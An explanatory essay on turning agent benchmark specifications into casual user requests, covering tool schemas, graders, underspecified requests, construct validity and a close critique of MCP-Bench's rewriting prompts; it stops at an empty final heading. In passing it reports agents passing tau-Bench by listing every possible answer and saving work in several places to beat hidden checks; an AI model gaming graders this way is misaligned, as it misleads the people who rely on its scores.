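# Rewriting agent benchmark tasks as casual user requests: realism and measured capability

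## What changes when a benchmark task becomes a casual request

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that do work by operating software. The system receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program or changing an airline booking, works on it over several steps, and gets a score that depends on the result. Designers often write these tasks as specifications that spell out the inputs, the expected output and sometimes the tools. Some designers now rewrite such a specification (the original task) as a message a person might type to an assistant (the rewritten request), because they consider this closer to real use. Scores can fall when the wording changes, and designers disagree about what a lower score means.

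### Agents, tools and schemas

The agent in these tests is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function, such as one that queries a database or runs a calculation. Many recent benchmarks connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for linking AI applications to data and software. A developer puts functions behind an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can then use them.

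The first example in the Model Context Protocol's tool specification, *Tools* (2026), is a weather service. Its tool has a name, `get_weather`, a one-line description, and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The schema has one entry, a required text input for the location, given as a city name or zip code. The client fetches the server's list of tools, and the model picks one and supplies a value, such as New York. The client then sends the call and receives a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The agent therefore normally sees the names, descriptions and schemas of the available tools, even if the user's message mentions none of them.

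Schemas can be much stricter than this. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a medical calculator that works out a child's blood pressure percentile. It requires six inputs: age in years, additional months, height in whole centimetres, sex, and two pressure readings within set ranges. A parent who writes that a nine-year-old's blood pressure looked a bit high has not given enough information to run the tool, so the agent has to find the other values, ask for them, or make them up.

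An agent's harness is the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tool calls. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. A comparison of two wordings of a task is therefore hard to interpret unless the harness stays the same.

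### How a run gets its score

Some graders inspect the state in which the agent left its environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome, in Anthropic's terms, is whether the reservation exists in the database. τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, uses such a check. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run succeeds if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information. State checks are easy to run and repeat, but they can mislead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, against 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some of those tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, so an unchanged database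 counts as correct.

Programming benchmarks mostly rely on unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a bug report from a public Python project and accepts its repair if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. A wrong repair can pass when the tests miss an edge case, and Zhu and colleagues report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

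Travel plans and literature summaries rarely suit either method, so designers have a second language model grade the agent's work against a rubric. The judge in MCP-Bench gives scores from 1 to 10 on criteria such as how many requirements the agent met and whether tool outputs support its claims. Anthropic considers such judges flexible, but warns that their verdicts vary between runs and that they need calibration against human graders.

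Benchmark designers usually decide in advance what the agent's work will be compared against, whether that is the contents of a database, a set of tests, or a written description of the intended task. If the agent cannot see this material, it is a hidden reference. Rewriting the request does not change the hidden reference.

Model output also varies, so designers usually run each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, while the stricter pass^k requires success in all k. An agent with a 75% chance of success on every attempt would score about 98% on pass@3 and 42% on pass^3. The choice of measure matters for vague requests because an agent that guesses differently each time can do well on pass@k.

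### One task in two wordings

Wang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite their tasks, and their prompt includes an example about a heat exchanger in both formal and casual wording. The formal version is "Calculate the thermal efficiency and optimize the heat exchanger parameters". In the casual version, a user says that fluid enters the exchanger at 80°C and leaves at 60°C, flowing at 0.5 kg/s. The user thinks the exchanger is not very efficient and wants help finding out what is going on and perhaps improving it. The formal version is abbreviated. A full original task would also include the figures, because the instructions for writing the originals require concrete values and give these same three as examples.

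The casual version changes the task as well as the tone. The formal wording requires a number and a set of optimal parameters, whereas the casual user wants an explanation, with improvement optional. The same prompt contains another casual version, in which the user asks for the current efficiency and for parameters to tweak. That user also mentions a manager who suspects that the plant wastes energy, and gives the flow rate as "about" 0.5 kg/s. Wang and colleagues present both versions as good examples, but the two differ in what the agent has to deliver and in how precisely they specify the flow rate. A rewrite can also add details, such as the manager, as well as remove them.

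None of these wordings names a tool or restricts what the agent may do. If the original task did both and also listed the steps, a rewrite could change six things.

| Part of the task | Original task | Rewritten request | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Calculate the thermal efficiency" | "It doesn't seem very efficient to me" | That the user wants a calculation |
| Tool names | Use `convert_temperature` for the units | No tool named | Which tools suit the job |
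| Steps | Convert units, find the heat transferred, then the efficiency, then vary the flow | No order given | The sequence of operations |
| Exact values | 0.5 kg/s | "about 0.5 kg/s" | Whether to calculate with 0.5 |
| Deliverable | Efficiency in per cent and a recommended flow rate | What is going on, and maybe an improvement | What would count as an answer |
| Constraints | Keep the outlet above 55°C and leave the live settings alone | No limits given | Which changes are allowed |

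If one rewrite makes all six changes, a drop in the score does not by itself show which change caused it. Huang and colleagues give some reason to expect that the changes affect scores differently. They divide a task into its goal (the final state and the deliverables), its context (the inputs and operational information) and its constraints (permitted actions and access rules). For each of 48 tasks, they wrote a full version and six variants, each mainly making one of these parts ambiguous or leaving it out. They scored every variant against the full intended task.

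Across 20,160 runs, the effect depended on which part of the request was unclear. An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and the experiment supplied no reply. Unclear context led agents to use about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per run, without any gain in success. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the rules fell by 73.0 points. Part of that fall follows from the experiment's design, because in the variants with missing constraints the grader still enforced rules that the request no longer contained.

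### The case for the casual wording and the case against it

Wang and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for naming the tool or the step in the task, because the agent then does not have to infer which tools are appropriate. On this view, the task writer has already done part of the job, and a high score shows only that the agent can do the rest. Users also do not write like that. Huang and colleagues note that users may lack the time or domain knowledge to state their goal, context and constraints in full.

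*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long office and software tasks, contains examples that support this position. In one, the agent has to audit a computing cluster's security and record the results in a spreadsheet. The user says only to update the Week3 sheet, so the agent has to open the sheets for the first two weeks to see how entries are formatted. In another, the user wants a personal web page updated after some papers have been accepted, and leaves the agent to find the repository and decide which files to edit. These requests are short, but the agent can recover the missing details from its environment. It is reasonable to expect an assistant to look for them.

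The opposing view is that a task description should make clear everything the grader checks. Anthropic advises this, and also that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run. Its example comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without specifying a file path, and the tests look for it at one particular path, a competent agent may fail only because it saved the script elsewhere. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information needed to determine which result is wanted. An agent that passes was lucky or shares the task author's habits about where to save scripts.

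The heat exchanger task also has a gap of this kind. If the hot fluid is water, it loses about 42 kW (0.5 kg/s × 4.18 kJ/(kg·°C) × 20°C). A common measure of efficiency divides this by the most heat the exchanger could have transferred, which depends on the cold stream's inlet temperature, and the user did not give that temperature. If the hot stream limits the transfer, the efficiency is 33% when the cold stream enters at 20°C and 67% when it enters at 50°C. An agent that assumes 20°C will fail if the hidden reference answer assumes 50°C, even though its thermodynamics are correct. The rewrite did not cause this gap, because a formal specification with the same three figures would also have it.

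Wang and colleagues tell the judge that an agent's interpretation of the rewritten request may differ from the original task and still be valid. But they also require it to mark task completion and tool selection against the original task, which the agent never saw. A judge that follows the second instruction strictly will penalise some of the interpretations that the first allows. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the tasks and is also the default judge, so it is conceivable that agents with similar habits have an advantage, though the published scores cannot settle whether they do.

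Removing a detail can also turn a request into a different but complete task. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that deletes information from long tasks in a controlled way, filters out such cases. It gives a language model the shortened request and the final responses from all the agent's attempts. If every attempt reached the same answer, and that answer completes the request exactly as written, *LHAW* discards the variant as a new task. Without this filter, agents would lose marks for doing what the user literally asked.

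### Realistic wording and valid scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon that the benchmark is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give consistent scores and still cover too little of its target. For agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues require that an agent be able to solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question, and that the grader report success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

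Casual wording most directly affects what Bean and colleagues call face validity, which is whether a test looks at first sight like a fair representation of its subject. They treat ecological validity, a test's relevance to real-world settings, separately. The missing file path shows the difference. People probably ask for scripts without saying where to save them, so the wording is realistic. But the marking is unrealistic, because the test records a failure where a person who found the script in a sensible folder would most likely use it or move it.

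A score on an unnaturally detailed specification can be valid evidence that an agent can execute a stated procedure with given tools, but it would be poor evidence that the agent can help someone who does not know which tools exist. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers control for unrelated abilities that could affect the result, and this advice applies to both formal and casual wordings. A formal task may partly measure skill with output formats, while a casual one may partly measure luck in guessing what its author left out. To test whether an agent can pick the right tool out of a hundred, a developer needs to leave the tool's name out of the request but has no reason to leave out the file path.

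## Which missing information calls for reasoning and which for guessing

A casual request can omit both a tool's name and the folder where a hidden test expects a script. The tool's name is recoverable, which means the agent can still find it through its tools, its environment or common knowledge. In this case, it can read the list of tools. The agent has no way to look up the folder, so it has to guess.

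The blood pressure calculator in MCP-Bench can involve both kinds of missing information. An agent that has the child's height in feet and inches can convert it to centimetres. If neither the request nor any file gives the height, only the parent can supply it.

### Where the missing detail can be found

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, includes this distinction in its definition of a task. Each task has an instruction, a starting environment state, an evaluation function, and a set K of information that only the user has. If K is empty, the instruction and the environment together contain everything the agent needs.

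In one example, an instruction to return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15 becomes "return the shirt I bought last week". The order history is set up to contain several shirts from that week, so the agent cannot tell which one the user means. If the history contained only one shirt, the same request would be complete. A designer therefore has to check what the environment contains, as well as the wording, to know whether the agent can recover a deleted detail.

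Sometimes even the user does not know the missing detail. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. A user asked for Python type hints to appear in a program's diagrams, but the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug report. A repair that produces correct diagrams fails if its function has a different name. OpenAI found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. It had selected tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

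Real requests leave out some information that an agent can work out and some that it cannot. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added in later messages, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project.

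Their running example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge the customer twice. The user never mentions double charges, but the agent can read the logs, and nobody would dispute that a customer should be charged only once.

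Some recoverable details are also harder to recover than others. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), which studies instructions to robots, found that gaps are easier to recover when the scene or the rest of the instruction constrains the answer. A robot can often resolve a vague reference to an object by looking, or work out an unstated action from the object and the desired result. Working out a physical goal from a general purpose or preference takes a different kind of inference. *LHAW* accounts for such differences by scoring how guessable each removable piece of a task is.

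### The limit on an agent that cannot ask

Suppose that a request leaves several readings open, that nothing in the environment decides between them, and that the agent cannot ask. Let pᵢ be the probability that the hidden reference accepts reading i. The reference accepts exactly one reading, so these probabilities add up to 1. Let qᵢ be the probability that the agent acts on reading i, and let s be its success rate on the original task, where it knows the right reading. If the agent has no other clue to the reference, then

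success rate = s × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ) ≤ s × max pᵢ

The sum in brackets is an average of the pᵢ weighted by the agent's choices, so it cannot exceed the largest pᵢ. An agent reaches that maximum by always acting on the most likely reading.

In a constructed example, an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, and rewriting leaves two possible readings of each task, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent can score at most 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, by always choosing the more likely reading. Its score falls by 36 percentage points although it has lost no skill. If it instead picks the two readings 60% and 40% of the time, it scores 0.9 × (0.36 + 0.16), or about 47%.

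These probabilities describe a collection of similar tasks. Any single task has a fixed reference, so an agent that always makes the same assumption on that task is either right every time or wrong every time.

An agent can exceed the limit if it has a clue to the reference, for example because it saw the answers in training or tends to make the same choices as the model that wrote the tasks. It can also exceed the limit by covering several readings at once, such as by saving a script in two folders. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-Bench overestimated performance by 40% because it let agents pass by listing every possible answer. A score above the limit is therefore a reason to look for leaks and lenient grading.

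Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, ran an experiment similar to the constructed example. One of their data science tasks originally told the agent to predict a column named `count`. They renamed the column `val_1`, added an artificial column `val_2` with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". They changed 51 tasks in this way. `val_1` was the right answer in 31 of them, so an agent that always chose it would have been right 61% of the time.

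The five agents that Stoisser and colleagues tested chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs, and some of the remaining runs produced no valid result. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.61 to 0.32. Runs that happened to choose the intended column scored about as well as runs on the original task, so the agents could still do the modelling. The scores fit the formula only loosely, because they are graded and a prediction of the wrong column can apparently still get partial credit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.49 on the ambiguous tasks, more than the 0.39 that the formula would allow under pass-or-fail scoring. Stoisser and colleagues call the hidden answer a scoring convention and think a good agent would notice that the request doesn't specify which column to predict, and ask.

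In *AmbiBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, two agents that did not ask questions completed none of the ambiguous tasks. One of them completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions.

A large drop in score means something different if the agent can recover the missing information. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the first instruction leaves out most of the requirements. Human reviewers checked that an agent could infer each requirement from the workspace, and that each requirement determined a single correct behaviour. If the reviewers were right, a proper investigation leaves only one reading of the task, so max pᵢ is 1 and the agent could in principle score as well as it would with the full specification. Eight leading models scored 53 to 67 points lower than they did with the full specification.

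Most of the failures came from poor use of evidence. Agents fixed the reported instance but missed the general rule, or never opened the record that would have shown them what to do. The scoring magnifies these mistakes because an agent must meet all five of a task's requirements to succeed. An agent that inferred each requirement 80% of the time, independently, would meet all five in only 33% of runs. Even so, a better agent could avoid the drop in scores without help, whereas no amount of investigation would have identified the column in *Ambig-DS*.

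### How repeated attempts hide the problem

If an agent guesses independently on each attempt and is right 60% of the time, the probability that it finds the accepted reading at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. A benchmark that reports pass@3 can therefore make an underspecified request seem to have almost no effect on performance. The table extends the constructed example, again assuming a 90% success rate once the agent has the right reading.

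| Constructed case | One attempt | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| Rewritten request, same reading every time | 54% | 60% | 44% |
| Rewritten request, new guess every time | 54% | 90% | 16% |

On the rewritten request, the two agents score the same on one attempt but differ by 30 points on pass@3, only because their guesses vary by different amounts. For an agent that makes a new guess on each attempt, the difference between the two wordings falls from 36 points on one attempt to 10 on pass@3. A user gains little from this, because the user has no hidden reference for identifying the successful attempt.

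Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how consistently agents solve the desktop computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. Ambiguous wording accounts for part of this gap. When the researchers used the evaluation scripts to write explicit success criteria into the instructions, the agent's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. With the original wording and up to five retries, in which the agent was told only that it had failed, the rate rose to 64.5%. The two changes helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 about equally, while Kimi 2.5 gained more from retries. The rewritten instructions revealed whatever the evaluation scripts checked, so these figures do not show how much of that information an agent could have worked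 out on its own.

### When inferring intent is a skill

Defenders of casual requests can reply that working out what someone wants is a large part of being useful. A human assistant who needed every requirement in writing would not keep the job for long. The blogger jonathanpgabor makes this argument in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* with an example from programming.

He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, a program that tracks changes to the files in a project folder, or repository. The result passed some simple tests but had a serious flaw, because it let the user commit and modify files outside the repository. When he gave the task to the stronger GPT-5.2-codex a few times, 75% of the runs still allowed changes to files outside the repository. The instructions did not forbid this, so an auditor would call a test for it too strict, since the agent would lose marks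 for breaking a rule it was never given. The designer could add the rule to the instructions, but if every such rule is included, the task measures only whether the agent can follow instructions and write the code. He suspects that such detailed instructions help explain why benchmark scores have risen faster than the practical value of coding agents. He advises benchmark designers to leave out requirements that would be obvious to a human developer.

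The argument depends on the word "obvious". One reader replied that a reasonable developer might agree that the program should eventually block such changes but not consider this essential in a first version, especially without knowing the program's purpose. If competent developers disagree about that, the test partly measures whether the agent shares the tester's priorities. The question matters because, as Huang and colleagues found, a completion score barely changes when constraints are missing.

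Researchers have used quite different standards for what an agent should infer. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled 60 requirements for three writing and explanation tasks and measured how often models met them when the prompt left them out. Models reliably met 41.1% of the unstated requirements. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather where it matters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. A requirement was listed if at least one of three annotators thought it important, so some of the failures may be omissions that the other two would not have minded.

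*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) sets a higher standard for inferring unstated needs. In one of its 205 scenarios, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earbuds. The agent should switch the phone to mono sound, because otherwise each listener hears only one stereo channel. Two independent experts checked every scenario for requirements that reflected only its author's idiosyncrasies, and a scenario was kept only if both approved it. The best of 16 models satisfied all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. The benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this figure doesn't show how often models miss unstated needs in general. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also acknowledge that the requirements reflect their own perspective and may not fit users of other ages or cultures.

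Their experts judged drafts that already contained the requirement, and people may find an answer more obvious once they have seen it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a similar weakness because its reviewers had seen the hidden tests. It accepts a specification only if three reviewers all find that it gives a competent engineer all the publicly relevant behaviour needed to pass those tests. By this standard, 575 specifications are adequate although no agent solved them blind.

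### Asking people who have not seen the answer

A better test of obviousness is whether independent human readers agree. A designer could give several people who know the field the rewritten request and the agent's files and tools, but not the original task or the answer key. Each reader would write down what they would deliver and which faults would make them reject someone else's work, and the designer would compare these answers with the key. If nearly all the readers arrive at the same requirement, an agent that misses it has shown a lack of skill. If six out of ten choose the reading that the key accepts and four choose another, the task has roughly the same kind of limit as the constructed example.

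Small panels can mislead, since all five readers on a panel would choose a certain reading about 5% of the time even if only 55% of qualified people held it. The procedure also costs more than a review by a language model, so a designer might reserve it for a random sample of tasks and for those that agents almost never solve. *BOBA* plans a similar check in which two reviewers per item and an adjudicator will judge 80 cases without seeing the developers' solution or any agent's result.

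Checking whether different agents agree would take less work, but agents can differ for reasons other than ambiguity. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) separates the ambiguity of a problem from the uncertainty of a model, since a model may give varied answers to a clear question that is too hard for it. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, uses the behaviour of many agents to classify implied requirements. It warns that some requirements it classes as ambiguous may be clear ones that many agents skip, partly because training rewards agents only for behaviour that tests check.

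For the Git task, agreement among readers would probably depend on how much they know about the program's purpose. A developer who knows that strangers will run it on a company's server has much more reason to block changes outside the repository than one who thinks it is a classroom exercise. A designer can therefore make a requirement fair to test by stating the program's purpose, without stating the requirement itself.

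### What the score is supposed to mean

Psychologists who design tests have terms for this problem. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. He named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test misses important parts of the ability (the construct) it is supposed to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside that ability also affects the scores, such as heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge, or a tendency to guess.

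A fully specified task measures too little of an agent's ability to help users who cannot write specifications. Rewriting it as a casual request can fix this, but it can also make scores vary for reasons unrelated to that ability. Messick divided such irrelevant variance into difficulty and easiness. If the request omits a file path that the agent has no way to find, the task is irrelevantly difficult for a competent agent, but irrelevantly easy for one that shares the task author's habits and guesses the path. The audits in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 coding tasks for similar faults and other defects, including tests that require behaviour, names or files the instruction never states, and instructions that give away the solution.

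More runs do not necessarily remove the problem. Messick was concerned with reliable variance, which recurs whenever the test is repeated. An agent that always saves scripts in the wrong folder will fail the same tasks every time, so averaging a hundred runs will make its score more precise without removing the effect of the folder choice.

Whether a source of difficulty is irrelevant depends on the ability the designer wants to measure. Messick's example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but was part of what American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. Similarly, inferring the need for mono sound is irrelevant to a test of tool use but relevant to a test of assistance. However, no reasonable definition of assistance includes guessing a file path that neither the user nor the environment reveals. Messick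 also cautioned that "authentic" simulations of real tasks are especially prone to irrelevant clues and difficulties.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same tradition to language models. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same capability should produce scores that converge, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that capability from others. If a designer claims that a casual rewrite measures inference, they could check whether its scores track other tests of inference. It would be evidence against that claim if the scores more closely tracked how much an agent resembles the model that wrote the tasks. As a more direct check, Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the components of a composite ability separately, and to report results on a modified dataset next to results on the original. For a rewrite, designers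 would score finding recoverable details separately from carrying out the task once its details are known.

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions for a sound benchmark into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. A task violates this condition when a capable agent can fail because it cannot recover a missing detail, or when an agent without the capability can succeed because the solution leaked. To support task validity, the checklist recommends verifying the reference answers and the setup, isolating the agent from the answers, providing an automatic solver, and inspecting unusual results in pilot runs. The automatic solver cannot detect a missing detail if its author wrote it with the answer key at hand, because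 the solver will already contain that detail, such as the folder where the script must be saved.

The checklist's grading rules are more useful here. Tasks that end in a single answer should state the required format and be hard to pass by guessing. For tasks that change an environment, the reference should include every state that a successful agent could reach. A designer who finds an unrecoverable detail can therefore either restore it to the request or accept every reasonable way of filling the gap. Restoring it is better if the user would care about the difference, as with the shirt to be returned. Otherwise, changing the grader makes more sense. In the type-hint task, for example, the tests could inspect the finished diagrams instead of importing `get_annotation`.

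## Writing the casual version: the MCP-Bench procedure

This section follows MCP-Bench step by step because its designers published all their prompts, from the one used to generate a task to the one used to grade the result. A team at Accenture's Center for Advanced AI released the benchmark in August 2025, and a longer version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The benchmark has 104 tasks, and the agent sees only the casual version of each.

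### From a set of tools to a detailed task

Wang and colleagues started from the tools rather than from user requests. They collected 28 MCP servers with 250 tools in total, covering fields such as finance, medicine, travel and I Ching divination. The servers vary a lot in size. FruityVice has one tool, which returns the nutritional values of a fruit, while Scientific Computing has 26 for matrix and vector calculations.

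OpenAI's o4-mini then read the tool descriptions of one, two or three servers and looked for dependency chains, in which one tool's output becomes another's input. Searching for a paper, fetching it and analysing it is a simple chain. The model could also invent dependencies to suit a scenario, for example by letting one tool's result decide which tool comes next. It wrote a detailed task around these chains and an analysis of the dependencies. The judge later uses this analysis, but the agent never sees it.

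The generation prompt calls for "MAXIMUM complexity requiring massive tool calls" and the use of every available server. To keep the task self-contained, o4-mini must also give concrete values, define the output format, avoid referring to outside files or databases, and write the task so that the agent never needs to ask for more information.

The finished requests show the effect of the rule about using every server. In one, a clinician asks for a full cardiovascular and kidney assessment of a 60-year-old woman with diabetes, and also for the nutrition facts for a medium apple and a medium banana. The task had to use Medical Calculator, BioMCP (a biomedical research server) and FruityVice, which only provides nutrition facts for fruit.

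Of the 104 final tasks, 56 use one server, 30 use two and 18 use three. Each server or combination of servers has two tasks on average, so the benchmark is broad but has little depth in any one field.

### The quality filter and the human check

A language model scored each task from 1 to 10 for solvability (whether the available tools can complete it) and for utility (whether anyone would need the result). Wang and colleagues discarded tasks that scored below 9.0 for solvability or 5.0 for utility. They used o4-mini for task synthesis as a whole, so it presumably both wrote and graded the tasks.

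On the prompt's scale, a solvability score of 8 or 9 still allows minor ambiguities, and a utility score of 4 or 5 means "Limited practical value, mostly academic exercise". The filter is therefore strict about whether the tools can complete the task, but it can pass a task that the grader rates as mostly academic.

The grader's input matters more for the rewrite. The paper describes rewriting as coming after filtering, but the filter prompt has a field for the casual version, labelled as what the agent sees, right below the detailed task. A grader that sees both versions can easily assume the agent was given a threshold or an output format that appears only in the detailed one. *BOBA*'s reviewers, who had seen the hidden tests, were in a similar position. A designer could avoid this by having the grader score the casual version before it sees the detailed one.

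The filter also doesn't check whether the casual version sounds natural or follows the rewriting rules. That was left to human inspectors, who checked whether the tasks were realistic, whether an agent could carry them out, and whether the dependency analysis made sense. The paper does not report how many inspectors there were or how many tasks they rejected, so it's hard to know how much this step contributed.

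### The rules for the rewrite

For the rewrite itself, o4-mini receives the detailed task and the number of available tools, but no list of their names. Wang and colleagues forbid it to use any of the following:

- tool names or technical details of the implementation
- names of servers or platforms, with arXiv, PubMed, Yahoo Finance and Google Maps as examples
- lists, enumerations or step-by-step instructions
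- formal task language, such as "perform", "conduct" or "I need to analyze"

The rest of the prompt describes how the imagined user should sound. The request should open with a problem or some context and tell a story that completely hides the task's structure. The user should hedge, with phrases like "not sure if" and "maybe", and mention something personal, such as a project or a question from the boss. The prompt also recommends contractions, an occasional filler word, some emotion where it fits, and approximate values where exact ones aren't needed.

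In one example, the formal instruction is "Search for recent papers on CRISPR and summarize the key findings". In the casual version, the user is giving a presentation on gene editing next week and wants to know the latest buzz about CRISPR and whether there are any breakthroughs. This version doesn't mention papers, so the agent has to work out that it should search for them.

Finally, each request has to end by demanding evidence in the user's own voice. For example, the model should have the user say they need real numbers because they can't go to their boss with just opinions, rather than write "Please provide evidence-based analysis with concrete data".

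### How the published requests compare with the rules

Wang and colleagues print nine of the 104 requests. The table shows whether each one follows the rules on lists and platform names, and which ones end with the same two formal sentences.

| Request | Bulleted list | Named source or platform | Same formal ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug resistance in melanoma | Yes | ClinVar, an FDA database | No |
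| Three days of camping in Yosemite | No | None | Yes |
| Best open-source news classifier | No | None | Yes |
| Five-day camping trip from Denver | No | None | Yes |
| Reproducible setup for a web app | Yes | Nix, Home Manager, nix-darwin | Yes |
| Egyptian furniture at the Met | No | The Met, Wikipedia | Yes |
| Portfolio calculation | Yes | None | No |
| Assessment of a 60-year-old patient | No | None | Yes |
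| Week-long hiking loop from Denver | No | None | No |

Only the hiking loop passes all three checks. The paper's examples are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the other 95 requests. But designers would probably show requests they were satisfied with.

Some of the names are hard to avoid. A student whose topic is Egyptian seating at the Metropolitan Museum has to mention the museum, and a developer whose team uses the Nix package manager has to mention Nix. ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, would have been easier to leave out. The user asks whether ClinVar lists a mutation as causing disease, which tells the agent which source to consult. Someone who didn't know the database would just have asked whether the mutation causes disease.

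The prompt's design may explain these lapses, since it bans every platform name but gives only four examples, which don't include ClinVar. A short script that searched each rewrite for bullet points and the names of the benchmark's servers and databases would have caught most of the cases in the table. A person could then have decided which names belonged to the subject.

Six requests end with the formal sentence "Please ensure all findings are supported by concrete data and verifiable sources", followed by another that asks for specific numbers instead of generalizations. In three of them, this ending comes right after "Thanks!" The published rewriting prompt gives a sentence much like the quoted one as an example of what to avoid. The ending has the same wording in all six requests and does not appear in the prompt, so a script probably added it after the rewrite.

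### What the requests give away

The Egyptian furniture request is more than 250 words long. It has no bullet points, which are banned, but it still lays out the task step by step. The student wants to find a chair in the museum's collection, look up ancient Egyptian furniture on Wikipedia, and then compare the two. Nearly every part of the request corresponds to one tool on the two servers.

| What the student wants | Tool with a matching description |
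|---|---|
| The name of the museum's Egyptian department | `list-departments` |
| Chairs with pictures | `search-museum-objects` |
| The date and materials of each chair | `get-museum-object` |
| A summary of the Wikipedia article | `get_summary` |
| The top five insights about New Kingdom pieces | `extract_key_facts` |
| A blurb on the "Construction and materials" part | `summarize_article_section` |
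| A handful of related topics | `get_related_topics` |

Words like "once", "after that" and "finally" also reveal the order of the steps. The student asks for the museum's object IDs, which the search tool returns but a professor would be unlikely to want. The agent has little planning left to do, though it still has to pick these tools out from those of ten distractor servers and judge whether a chair really dates from the New Kingdom.

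The student doesn't know what the museum calls its Egyptian department, but can name a section of the Wikipedia article. o4-mini wrote the original task from a prompt that described the tools but didn't include the article, so it may have guessed that such a section exists. If it doesn't, a sensible agent would summarise whatever the article says about materials.

The request about the 60-year-old patient makes the tools even easier to identify. The paper prints a list of useful tools beside each request, and this request follows the first ten entries in order, from body mass index and two measures of kidney function to the apple and banana. It also names most of the formulas, including "Cockcroft-Gault", which matches a tool called `crcl_cockcroft_gault`. The clinician asks for the 4-2-1 rule for the patient's drip, although the server offers it as a calculator for children. In the web app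 request, the user first asks for about 500 words of documentation and later for "about 500 tokens' worth", although tokens are a language model unit and an odd way to measure a README file.

The news classifier request is a much better test of tool choice. The user's boss wants the open-source model with the highest F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) for sorting news into four categories. The user also wants to know whether any paper from the past three months reports a score at least five points higher. The request does not mention Hugging Face, the platform whose server can search for such models, so the agent has to work out that it needs to search a model catalogue for the first question and the research literature for the second.

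Many of these leaks probably happen because the tasks are so large. If the judge scores a dozen requirements, the agent loses points for any the rewrite leaves out, even though it could not have known about them. But a rewrite that includes all twelve becomes a list, whatever its tone. Smaller tasks would make it easier to write requests that are both natural and fair. Two or three requirements fit into a couple of casual sentences and can still take many tool calls to meet.

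The demand for evidence reveals part of the marking scheme, because one of the judge's scores depends on how many of the agent's claims are supported by tool outputs. This makes the marking fairer and fits Anthropic's advice that a task should make clear whatever the grader checks, but it means MCP-Bench can't measure whether agents back up their claims without being told to. Repeating a fixed sentence across tasks also makes the benchmark easy to recognise for any model whose training data included it.

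### How the judge marks a run

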